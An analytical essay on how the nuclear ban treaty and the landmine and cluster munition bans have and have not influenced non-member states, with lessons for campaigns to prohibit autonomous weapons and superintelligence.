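# Lessons of the Nuclear Ban Treaty for Campaigns to Prohibit Autonomous Weapons and Superintelligence

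## How a treaty is meant to work on states that refuse to sign it

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it at the United Nations, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021. None of the nuclear-armed states attended the negotiations. Governments without nuclear weapons, including Austria and Mexico, pushed for the treaty alongside the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of several hundred non-governmental organisations that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

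Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, borrowed much of its method from earlier weapons bans. Other campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In both cases the main developers reject a ban, so the campaigns depend on whether a prohibition can change the behavior of those who refuse it.

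A treaty legally binds only the states that join it. De Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, a study for the French defence research institute IRSEM, adds that every TPNW member had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. ICAN nonetheless declared the weapons outlawed. NATO objected in 2017 that a treaty without any nuclear-armed state "will not be effective, will not reduce nuclear arsenals".

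Supporters concede that the treaty does not legally bind states that refuse to sign it. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, write that it is meant to make nuclear weapons and their owners disreputable, and so provoke political debate inside the nuclear-armed states and their allies. According to an article in E-International Relations, ICAN's leaders had read the scholarship on how weapons become unacceptable when they chose this approach, and they argued that the treaty's power would come from norms, with no need for inspectors or interdiction. The states that negotiated the treaty had a further motive, which *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* calls self-empowerment. They had waited decades for the five recognised nuclear powers to act, and now acted without them.

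### What a stigma is

The idea comes from sociology. Erving Goffman, in a 1963 book that Sauer and Reveraert quote, defined stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". An attribute becomes discrediting when a society picks it out from many differences and treats it as a failing. Stigma hurts because the stigmatized person usually shares the society's standards.

Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies the idea of stigma to states. Following the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, she divides stigmatizing into four steps. A group labels a difference, ties the label to a stereotype, separates "us" from "them", and then takes status away from the labelled and treats them worse. Her example of a label that falls short of full stigma is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries and even affects how much aid they get, but lacks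 the last step. Applied to weapons, then, a shared judgement that a weapon or technology is unacceptable counts as stigma only if its holders lose reputation, partners or support because of it.

### From the treaty text to a change of conduct

The mechanism begins with a clear category, because people have to be able to tell what is forbidden from what is permitted. Such categories do not follow from physics. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) that the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima caused less destruction than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier, yet the atomic bomb became taboo. In the 1950s senior American officials expected the opposite. Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them (Tannenwald, *Stigmatizing the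 Bomb*, 2005).

The next step is to set a public rule, and a treaty has advantages over general moral criticism in doing this. Its text defines what is forbidden, its list of members shows which states have joined, and joining takes a formal act of state, which makes the commitment more believable than a speech. The NPT could not set a rule against possession because it tolerates five nuclear powers pending disarmament, so those states can keep nuclear weapons and remain members in good standing. The ban treaty has no such exception. Considine notes that its supporters expect the norm against possession to grow stronger as more states join.

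The rule then has to attach a label to the holdouts, the states or companies that have or are building a technology and refuse a ban on it. "Non-party" is the legal term for any state that has not joined a treaty, whether or not it owns the weapon. Most writers on nuclear weapons speak of stigmatizing the weapon, not its owner, and defenders of nuclear weapons also prefer this. Sauer and Reveraert think it makes no sense, because only the owner can change its behaviour.

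Someone must then turn the label into pressure on the holdout. Few governments will impose sanctions on Washington or Moscow over nuclear policy, so the theory relies on the holdout's allies, banks, suppliers, scientists and voters. Sauer and Reveraert describe how this could work in finance: customers leave a bank that lends to makers of nuclear weapons, the bank worries about its reputation and stops lending, and the industry that lobbies for the arsenal finds it harder to borrow. KBC, a large Belgian bank, did drop such firms in 2018 and cited the treaty. In the Netherlands, a petition with 40,000 signatures forced a parliamentary debate in 2016, and the country was later the only NATO member at the negotiations. But some of the pressure that advocates credit to the ban began before it. Norway's state pension fund had excluded Lockheed Martin and other firms over their nuclear work by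 2015, two years before there was a treaty.

Finally the holdout changes course, either because its leaders come to believe in the norm or because the public makes the old policy too hard to maintain. Sauer and Reveraert's best example is South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal around 1990. Archbishop Desmond Tutu recalled President F. W. de Klerk describing this as part of the passage from pariah state to accepted member of the family of nations. The example is awkward because apartheid had done far more than the bomb to make South Africa a pariah, and no ban treaty existed. Their other cases, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, gave up Soviet warheads under pressure from stronger Western states.

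The theory depends on whether weaker states can stigmatize stronger ones, because Link and Phelan hold that only a group with power can impose a stigma, and in the nuclear case the states trying to impose it are the weaker side. Sauer and Reveraert answer with the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished strength, which a single actor has, from power, which belongs to people acting together. By that definition, the 122 states had power that they had never organised. Arendt's distinction explains well how they adopted a treaty despite a boycott, but it does much less to explain why a government that regards its warheads as the guarantee of its survival would give them up.

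### How states respond to the label

Adler-Nissen's main contribution is to treat the accused state as an actor with choices. She distinguishes three responses. West Germany accepted the stigma of Nazism, and over decades its leaders acknowledged the crimes, tied the country into European institutions and restored its ordinary standing. Austria rejected the stigma in 2000, when other European countries imposed boycotts and symbolic sanctions after a far-right party entered its government. Austrians replied that they had voted in a free election and were as European as anybody, and they took the end of the sanctions as a victory. Cuba made American condemnation a source of pride. Adler-Nissen calls this counter-stigmatization, in which the target builds its own system of honour and treats exclusion as proof of virtue.

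In her account, acceptance is likely when the target shares the norm in question and lacks the resources to ignore the criticism. Very powerful states may feel that they can ignore it. Nuclear-armed states seem unlikely to meet either condition. Britain and France have long treated the bomb as a mark of rank, and Sauer and Reveraert admit that no stigma exists as long as the owners do not find the weapons abhorrent. Advocates reply that the owners already partly share the norm, since in 2010 the NPT's members, including its nuclear powers, jointly expressed deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons.

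Sauer and Reveraert also describe some quieter responses. Israel avoids the subject by neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. India admits to its arsenal but blames China and Pakistan for it. Shaming can also backfire, as it did in Austria, where support for the European Union fell and nationalism grew.

An angry reaction therefore proves little about whether the treaty is working. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament organisation, took the hostility of Britain, France and the United States as a sign that they expected the treaty to damage their standing as legitimate owners of nuclear weapons. Sauer and Reveraert class the same three governments' joint statement as a rejection of the stigma, a response that may make them more determined to keep their weapons. If compliance and anger both count as success, no reaction could count against the theory.

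### The older taboos on gas and nuclear use

The best evidence that disrepute can restrain powerful states comes from chemical and nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald list cases of non-use that the usual explanation, fear of retaliation in kind, does not cover. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, though it would have worked and Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. Nor did it use nuclear weapons in Korea or at Dien Bien Phu, during a decade when it held a virtual monopoly, or against Iraq in 1991. Price and Tannenwald do not credit morality alone, and also give weight to chance, a shortage of bombs and doubts about military effect. They argue that legal and moral opposition also restrained the use of gas indirectly, by keeping it from becoming a standard weapon, so that armies entered the Second World War unprepared to use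 it.

Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, a belief that using the weapon is wrong and dangerous, from the behaviour of not using it. The evidence for the taboo is in how leaders talk, which agreements they sign and what their forces plan for. Her history is encouraging for campaigners, because the nuclear taboo grew despite open resistance from the United States, and much of the pressure came from the peace movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb.

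They won only a narrow norm, however. Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, counts only dropping or launching a weapon other than in a test as "use", which excludes deterrence, threats and reliance on an ally's arsenal. The nuclear taboo is a use norm, a rule that limits how states use a technology but leaves them free to develop and own it. The TPNW is a comprehensive ban, which covers development, possession and use. A nuclear power would have to give up much more under a comprehensive ban. It can obey a use norm and keep every warhead, and it gains when its rivals obey too, so its acceptance of such a norm is weak evidence that a comprehensive ban would influence it.

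### Who writes the rule

The TPNW follows an approach that campaigners call humanitarian disarmament, in which willing states and non-governmental organisations lead the making of a treaty that bans a weapon because of the harm it does to people. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines set the pattern, and ICAN's founders followed it.

The approach depends on the choice of forum. Talks on autonomous weapons usually take place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework in Geneva with 128 members. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. States negotiated the nuclear ban at a conference under UN General Assembly rules, which allow votes, in meetings that Mines Action Canada describes as "open to all states and blockable by none". Voting lets willing states finish a strong text while unwilling states stay away. Consensus keeps the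 military powers in the room and gives each of them a veto, but any rule that passes has their agreement from the start. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020; this is Frank Sauer, not the Sauer of the stigma article) points out that the CCW's consensus rule is a tradition that the convention itself does not require.

Mines Action Canada argues that states should ban a weapon early, because nearly 72 years passed between Hiroshima and the TPNW, while arsenals grew and states built budgets and doctrines around them. A preventive ban, adopted before a technology is in general use, faces opposition from fewer entrenched owners. But its campaigners have no victims to show, whereas photographs of people who had lost limbs did much to win the landmine treaty.

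### The two AI targets

Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. A few exist already; Rosert and Sauer name the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a target. They doubt that a stigma will take hold easily, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add, in degrees, to almost any weapon. An autonomous drone may look the same as a remotely piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound. Many governments and campaigners have therefore turned to a positive standard, meaningful human control, which would require people to retain real control over each use of force. Its details remain in dispute. The holdouts are mainly states, since governments commission these weapons and decide how to use them.

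Superintelligence is harder to categorize. Nobody has built it, and it is defined by how well a system performs, so it would emerge gradually from research that is otherwise legal and profitable. The holdouts are both states and the companies developing the technology. These companies depend on customers, investors and a small pool of specialists who can leave, so a bad reputation may hurt them more than it would any defence ministry. But a treaty binds a company only through the government that has jurisdiction over it. If that government doesn't join, the company has no legal duty under the ban, and both may tell the public that a rival abroad leaves them no choice.

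### Four signs of an effect

The obvious way to test whether a ban affects states that refuse to sign it is to see whether they keep producing, selling, deploying and using the weapon after others have banned it. Signatures and indignation do not settle the question, because the test must be able to show that the ban has failed. The comparison has to start before the treaty, and even then a drop only suggests that the ban worked, since armies also abandon weapons that are obsolete or expensive.

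The second sign is how they justify themselves. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, the government and its opponents both denied responsibility. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the denials strengthened the norm, because each side took it for granted that no legitimate actor could admit to using gas. A state that denies or makes excuses concedes something to the rule, while one that openly defends the weapon as good for peace, as nuclear powers do with their arsenals, concedes almost nothing. But a government can deny using gas and go on using it, so its denials are weaker evidence than its conduct.

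The third sign is the conduct of third parties. The treaty is meant to influence allies, lenders, suppliers, scientists and voters, who then put pressure on the states that refuse to sign. Their disapproval has an effect only if they give something up for it, such as a contract, an investment or a job, or change their vote.

The hardest test is whether restraint survives a security crisis. The nuclear taboo has faced this test several times. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) describes how the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and how advisers gave President Kennedy a plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961 whose last phase was general nuclear war. Restraint held both times, though Price and Tannenwald accept that the United States may never have faced a case in which its vital interests were at stake. They cite the Pacific war as an example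 of restraint with gas, but Dolan's *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013) finds that General George Marshall proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan argues that a taboo loses much of its hold on a decision-maker when it conflicts with another obligation he feels bound by. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began thirteen months after the ban treaty entered into force, has since tested the stigma on possession. According to *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*, leaders of many threatened countries concluded from the invasion that they should rely more on nuclear deterrence, and South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol briefly argued for a national bomb.

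## The nuclear ban treaty from 2010 to its first review in 2026

When peace and medical groups founded ICAN in 2007, two years after a disappointing review of the NPT, it at first promoted a model convention that would enter into force only once every nuclear-armed state had ratified it, so any one of them could have blocked it. The treaty that governments adopted in 2017 needed ratification by any fifty states, so it could enter into force without the nuclear powers.

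### How the treaty was made

The change of plan began with the NPT members' 2010 statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. The statement created no obligations, but it allowed governments without the weapons to talk about what a nuclear explosion does to people, which required no expertise in missiles or deterrence theory.

Norway hosted a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013. Mexico held another in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria a third in Vienna that December. France, Russia, Israel and North Korea attended none of them. The United States and Britain came only to Vienna, as did China, which attended informally. Austria then put forward a pledge to close what it called a legal gap. Treaties had banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but no worldwide treaty banned nuclear ones. In all, 127 states signed up to the pledge.

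In October 2016 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on whether to open negotiations on a nuclear ban treaty. Most of the nuclear-armed states and their allies voted against. According to Sauer and Reveraert, China, India and Pakistan abstained, as did the Netherlands, the only NATO member to do so, and North Korea voted in favour. The full Assembly approved the talks in December. About 135 states then drafted the text in less than four weeks, but North Korea did not take part. The conference had to vote on the text because the Netherlands refused to join a consensus. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained.

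Besides banning ownership of nuclear weapons, the treaty forbids members to host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone with a forbidden activity, so a NATO country that stores American bombs would have to send them back if it joined. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its arsenal and then join, or it can join first, take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them on an agreed schedule of at most ten years. VietnamPlus reported that members were still working on a way to verify the destruction when they met in 2026.

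### Why ICAN went ahead without the nuclear powers

According to *The TPNW* (Nystuen, Egeland and Hugo, 2018), a defence of the treaty funded by New Zealand's government, campaigners always believed that a treaty including the nuclear powers would be better. Supporters decided that one without them was still worth having, partly because it would put nuclear weapons in the same legal category as chemical and biological ones. They also hoped to turn the majority's impatience into political pressure. Under the conference's voting rules, they needed the support of only two thirds of the states present.

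Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's executive director, said in 2017 that she expected stigma to make it harder for governments to justify owning nuclear weapons and planning to use them. Governments care how the world sees them, she argued, and a weapon that the world finds unacceptable may not fit the identity they want. ICAN's briefing *A ban on nuclear weapons* adds that outlawed weapons lose political status, and with it the money for producing them.

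Pakistan told a General Assembly committee in 2017 that an initiative without the main states "would not lead to any real change on ground". *Towards the Prohibition of Nuclear Arms?* (2017), a paper from the French institute IRSEM, raises a more fundamental objection. It starts from the premise that nuclear weapons deter because their consequences are catastrophic, so a defender of deterrence can accept everything that the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki say. Photographs of landmine victims embarrassed armies because few generals would claim that minefields were meant to maim farmers, whereas nuclear planners want adversaries to believe that their weapons would cause horrific suffering.

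The humanitarian evidence cannot settle the matter alone, so campaigners also have to argue that deterrence will one day fail. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, said there that it "defies credibility" to think states could keep these weapons for ever and never use them, even by accident. If, for illustration, the risk of use were one per cent a year, the chance of at least one use in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. But nobody knows the yearly figure, and a government that thinks its arsenal prevents an invasion can accept the calculation and still refuse to disarm before its rivals do.

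### Whom the treaty could stigmatize

Sauer and Reveraert asked in 2018 which of the nine nuclear-armed states might give way. They doubted that leaders would soon come to believe in the norm themselves, because strategic thinking changes slowly and because armed forces, laboratories and manufacturers defend their budgets. They expected more from public pressure in democracies, where citizens can argue with their government.

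Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the country most likely to yield. It had an active peace movement, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition Labour Party, had said that he would never push the button. The Scottish National Party opposed nuclear weapons and had gained seats, and the Liberal Democrats had little enthusiasm for Trident, the country's submarine-based nuclear force. Only the Conservatives wanted to renew it in full. If Britain yielded, they thought, others might follow.

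Britain, Sauer and Reveraert's most promising case, has so far moved away from the ban, though its politics could change again. Corbyn lost the 2019 general election. In its Integrated Review of March 2021, two months after the treaty entered into force, the government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads. Labour returned to power in 2024 on a manifesto that promised four new submarines to carry nuclear weapons.

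Because the treaty's supporters rely on public debate, the pressure to disarm would fall on Britain, France and the United States, and hardly at all on Russia, China or North Korea. Voters in the democracies can see this, so defenders of these countries' nuclear arsenals can easily reply that the pressure is one-sided.

### Membership and the Review Conference

When the first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories. Together they make up a majority of the world's countries, as General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman noted in a speech covered in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

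Growth in the treaty's membership has slowed. The treaty had a little over 50 parties when it entered into force in January 2021, and the United Nations counted 73 in February 2025 in *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*, an increase of more than five a year. Only two more joined in the next 21 months. At least 47 of the 122 governments that voted for the text in 2017 have not become parties. ICAN's case relies on growing membership, so the slowdown weakens it.

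Votes at the UN have not changed much either. In December 2025, 62 per cent of UN members supported a resolution urging all remaining states to join the treaty, Christopher Watterson wrote in a 2026 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. That is about 120 states, almost exactly the number that voted to adopt the treaty. Among the nine nuclear-armed states and the 32 allies that rely on American, British or French nuclear protection, the best result he found was an abstention by Australia. In the 2016 vote on opening treaty talks, three nuclear-armed states abstained and a fourth voted yes. A government can more easily tolerate talks than urge everyone to join the result, but the holdouts have still not moved closer to the treaty.

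The Review Conference had to take stock of the first five years and set priorities for the next five. Much of its business concerned people already harmed by nuclear explosions. The treaty obliges members to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land, and Kazakhstan and Kiribati are leading work on a trust fund to pay for both, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*. Members had hoped to set up the fund in March 2025. This work could do some good whatever the nuclear powers decide. The result of the conference was still open on the morning of 4 December, its last day, when ICAN was advertising a live stream of the session and had announced no final document.

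### What the holdouts did

All nine nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons. Sauer and Reveraert put the world total at about 15,000 warheads in 2018, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Little of the drop is due to the treaty, because most of it comes from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, a process both began long before 2017. Rahman warned the Review Conference that the stockpile is likely to grow again.

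The older agreements have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries without binding limits on those arsenals for the first time since 1972. In May, the NPT review conference failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row, even though negotiators had already removed from the draft a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for New START.

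During the ban treaty's Review Conference, ICAN reported that the French National Assembly had voted to expand support for survivors of French nuclear tests in Algeria and Polynesia. The vote fits the treaty's aims, but it extends a policy older than the treaty, because France passed its first compensation law for test victims in 2010.

States outside the treaty have not begun to make excuses for their nuclear weapons. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying at the opening of the conference that nuclear weapons are becoming more prominent in security doctrines and political rhetoric. Some US allies are more reticent. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey do not confirm that they store American bombs. Sauer and Reveraert interpret this silence as an attempt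 to avoid stigma, but these governments were just as silent before anyone proposed the ban.

There is slightly more evidence of change among third parties. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counted 18 financial institutions that excluded nuclear weapons companies in 2016, up from eight in 2014, but this rise came before the treaty. Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the members' first meeting in 2022, but no NATO country has joined the treaty. Opinion polls in the nuclear-armed states are weaker evidence, because people can favour a ban without changing their vote over it.

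Russia's war in Ukraine has been the treaty's hardest test. Russian leaders have made nuclear threats, which the treaty forbids, but Russia is not a member. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but nobody had used one in any war since 1945, so this restraint is not evidence that the treaty works. Sweden's behaviour is more informative. It voted for the treaty in 2017 and studied whether to join. In June 2022, a month after applying to NATO, it attended the first meeting of the treaty's members as an observer and strongly criticised the treaty. It joined NATO in March 2024, choosing nuclear protection because it felt threatened.

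The Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the treaty, reached a similar verdict in its statement to the Review Conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). The association credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear use, threats and testing, but said that it "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear powers to disarm. It asked members to press the United States, Russia and China for serious talks and for a freeze on the size of their forces, which would let them keep all their existing weapons.

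### Is five years too soon to judge?

Watterson thinks time will not help the treaty, and he predicts that it will be in no better position at its next review. He argues that it has failed to persuade the governments that would have to give up nuclear weapons because its advocates have not shown how those governments would stay safe. Nuclear-armed rivals such as India and China, or the United States and the Soviet Union, have avoided major direct wars. To win over these governments, campaigners would have to show that luck or something else other than nuclear weapons explains this. They would also have to show that conventional weapons could do the same job and that inspectors could detect cheating.

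This requires campaigners to win an argument with defence ministries, whereas ICAN planned to bypass them and appeal to the public. But people in Tallinn or Seoul, who live close to a nuclear-armed neighbour, may well ask the same question about their safety, which the humanitarian case does not address.

ICAN replies that norms take time. It notes that France and China opposed the NPT when other states negotiated it but felt compelled to join decades later, and that today's leaders will not stay in power for ever. The NPT is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because France and China joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear-weapon states and were allowed to keep all their warheads, which the ban treaty would require them to give up. ICAN's other examples, South Africa and Kazakhstan, disarmed without a ban treaty.

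The argument that the ban needs decades to work can excuse any result unless it comes with interim signs of progress. These would include steady growth in membership, an ally of a nuclear power joining, a nuclear-armed government no longer defending deterrence in public, or a parliament citing the ban when it refuses money for a new warhead. Membership growth has nearly stopped, and no country under American nuclear protection has joined. If the 2030s pass in the same way, saying that the ban needs decades will be a poor defence of it.

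### Does the holdouts' hostility show that the treaty works?

Some campaigners, including Mines Action Canada, are encouraged by the nuclear powers' anger at the treaty. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". The campaigners reason that three powerful governments would not bother to denounce a treaty that did not matter.

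The nuclear powers' hostility is evidence of the treaty's effect only if they are more likely to denounce a working treaty than a useless one. Suppose they would denounce a working treaty 95 times out of 100 and a useless one 90 times out of 100. After hearing the denunciation, someone who first thought the treaty equally likely to be working or useless should raise their estimate that it works from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to think the two probabilities really are close.

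One reason to object is legal. A rule that enough states follow and accept as law can become customary international law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. A state can escape such a rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. Government lawyers would therefore advise objecting even to a treaty they expected to fail, and the three governments did insist in their statement that their legal obligations had not changed. Objecting also takes little effort. The timing counts against the campaigners' argument too, because most of the nuclear powers voted against the negotiations in October 2016, before there was a text that could have affected them.

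The better version of the argument concerns allies. Brad Roberts, a former senior American defence official, warned in 2018 that the treaty would do "significant damage" to the American nuclear umbrella if allies joined it. His worry was practical, since an ally that joined could no longer host American weapons or help plan their use. Nystuen and colleagues think that complaints about voting rules and missing inspections conceal the real objection, which is that the treaty makes deterrence illegitimate. They may well be right, but this shows only that the holdouts understood the plan and wanted it to fail, not that the plan worked.

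If the ban treaty were putting pressure on the states that refuse to join, their opposition should change as the pressure grew. They might offer concessions to divide its supporters, or speak differently about their weapons. The nuclear powers have made concessions before, calming the other NPT members with promises of disarmament at the reviews of 1995, 2000 and 2010. In 2026, with the ban treaty in force for five years, the NPT conference could not agree on even a diluted text. Otherwise, the opposition is mostly routine, with the same governments voting against the same resolution each year. The pattern would be much the same if the treaty had no effect on them.

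Private pressure on allies would leave less evidence. If diplomatic records later show that Washington gave an ally something valuable to keep it out of the treaty, ICAN's argument will be much stronger, because the ban will have led the United States to make a concession.

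## Landmines and cluster munitions: what the bans did to states outside them

Two older treaties show better than the nuclear ban how a ban affects states outside it, because they have had longer to work. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlaws anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlaws bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions don't explode when they land and, like mines, can injure people years later. The United States, Russia and China refused to join either treaty. The campaigns behind the bans have regularly published reports on who makes, sells and uses the weapons, so there is a long record of what states outside the treaties did.

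### A mine treaty in fourteen months

The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines only limited how armies could use them. By the early 1990s mines were injuring thousands of civilians a year in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, often long after the fighting had ended. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to seek a complete ban.

CCW members reviewed the protocol in 1995 and 1996. They agreed to ban blinding lasers, but because decisions required consensus, they made only modest changes to the rules on mines. The new text required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and required those laid outside marked and guarded areas to destroy themselves after a set time. States could put off these changes for nine years, and an army with modern mines could go on laying them.

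In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a landmine ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and the negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. Rosert and Sauer note that they could adopt it by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

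The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and the right to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. According to the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December. If the United States had been able to block the text, it would probably have won at least the Korean exception, and other armies could then have asked for their own.

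Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the success of the landmine process, and of the later one on cluster munitions, to a shared aim, voting, a firm deadline and wide participation. It recommends the same method for autonomous weapons. These features explain how quickly the treaties appeared, but not whether the treaties influenced the governments that stayed out.

### How Britain changed sides on cluster munitions

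The cluster munitions treaty began in much the same way. Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon left hundreds of thousands of unexploded submunitions in fields and villages. That November, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started its own talks. States adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

Britain at first tried to weaken the text. It had fired cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq, and its Ministry of Defence wanted to keep some of them. *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), by the political scientist Margarita Petrova, attributes the government's eventual concession to the two processes named in its title.

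Britain was trapped by its own argument. Ministers wanted to keep cluster munitions and still appear humane, so they made reliability the test of an acceptable weapon. They distinguished "dumb" submunitions, which often failed to explode, from "smart" ones with a self-destruct device. In March 2007 Britain withdrew its older types and kept a submunition called the M85, which was supposed to fail about once in a hundred times. Researchers then examined strikes in Lebanon and found M85s failing about ten times as often, so the M85 did not meet the government's own standard.

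Campaigners made sure British ministers knew that Britain could win praise by securing the popular treaty on cluster munitions instead of obstructing it. On 28 May 2008 Prime Minister Gordon Brown overrode the Ministry of Defence and gave up all of Britain's cluster munitions. Several other reluctant governments dropped their objections soon afterwards.

Petrova's case is good evidence that public argument can change the policy of a major military power. But Britain reluctantly took part in the talks rather than staying outside them, and it already claimed to share the treaty's purpose. It also got a concession, since the final text lets members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Campaigners have much less leverage over a government that never claims to be humane about the weapon, or whose newspapers cannot embarrass it.

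### Bower's argument about non-members

Adam Bower argued more broadly in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), a study of the mine treaty, that the ban had changed the setting in which all states act. Many theories of international relations predict that a treaty will achieve little if the strongest states reject it. But the ban is part of the wider laws of war, which the holdouts accept. A government that recognises a duty to spare civilians finds it awkward to defend mines without qualification, so it tends to describe its own mines as a special case or a temporary need. On this view, non-members change their behaviour without accepting the legal obligation.

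The United States is the best example of a state that limited its use of anti-personnel mines without joining the Mine Ban Treaty. In 1998 President Clinton set a goal of joining by 2006 if the armed forces found alternatives. In 2014 President Obama gave up using the mines anywhere except the Korean peninsula. American forces are known to have used them only once between the 1991 Gulf War and 2026, in Afghanistan in 2002.

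The order of events is a problem for the argument that the mine ban treaty changed US behaviour. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. It stopped production around the time of the treaty talks. The campaign against mines may deserve some credit for the steps that came before the treaty, but the treaty cannot have caused them. *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a favourable view of bans but concedes that a causal link is difficult to prove.

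### What the counts show

By about 2017, according to CSIS, 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made anti-personnel mines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that once made cluster munitions. Most of those that stopped are treaty members keeping their promises. UN News (2025) reports that Argentina is the only former producer of cluster munitions that has not joined the convention. In 2026, researchers counted 18 states that produced cluster munitions or reserved the right to, none of them members. The count rose from 17 a year earlier because researchers added Ukraine after re-examining evidence of a missile test in 2019.

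Some companies in non-member states did stop making cluster munitions. Textron, the last American maker, announced in 2016 that it would end production, a few months after Washington held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths in Yemen. Textron blamed weak orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. In Israel, the arms company Elbit bought the country's last known manufacturer in 2018 and said it would drop the product. The British bank HSBC sold its Elbit shares that year over cluster munitions. In these cases, lenders, customers and officials put commercial pressure on the weapon's makers, as the theory of stigma predicts.

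The Israeli case also shows how easily a government can undo such a change. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped making cluster munitions (The National, 2026). In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaign's annual report. Disapproval had driven some investors away from a private company, but it did not stop one state outside the ban from ordering the weapons from another.

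The norm did best at curbing trade in anti-personnel mines. By the late 1990s, governments had almost stopped exporting them openly, even those that never joined the treaty, although the decline began before it. Trade in cluster munitions, which at least 15 countries had once supplied to at least 60 others, also shrank, but only while no one urgently needed them. No member of the convention is known to have broken its rule on transfers since 2010, but recent deals among non-members include North Korean weapons that Russian forces fired in Ukraine.

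The figures on use are less encouraging. CSIS found that only Myanmar and North Korea had laid anti-personnel mines in the year before it wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest Landmine Monitor, lists Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine as users. Ten countries, none of them members of the convention on cluster munitions, used those weapons in the fifteen years after states agreed it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). An attack in Mali, which is a member, remains unattributed.

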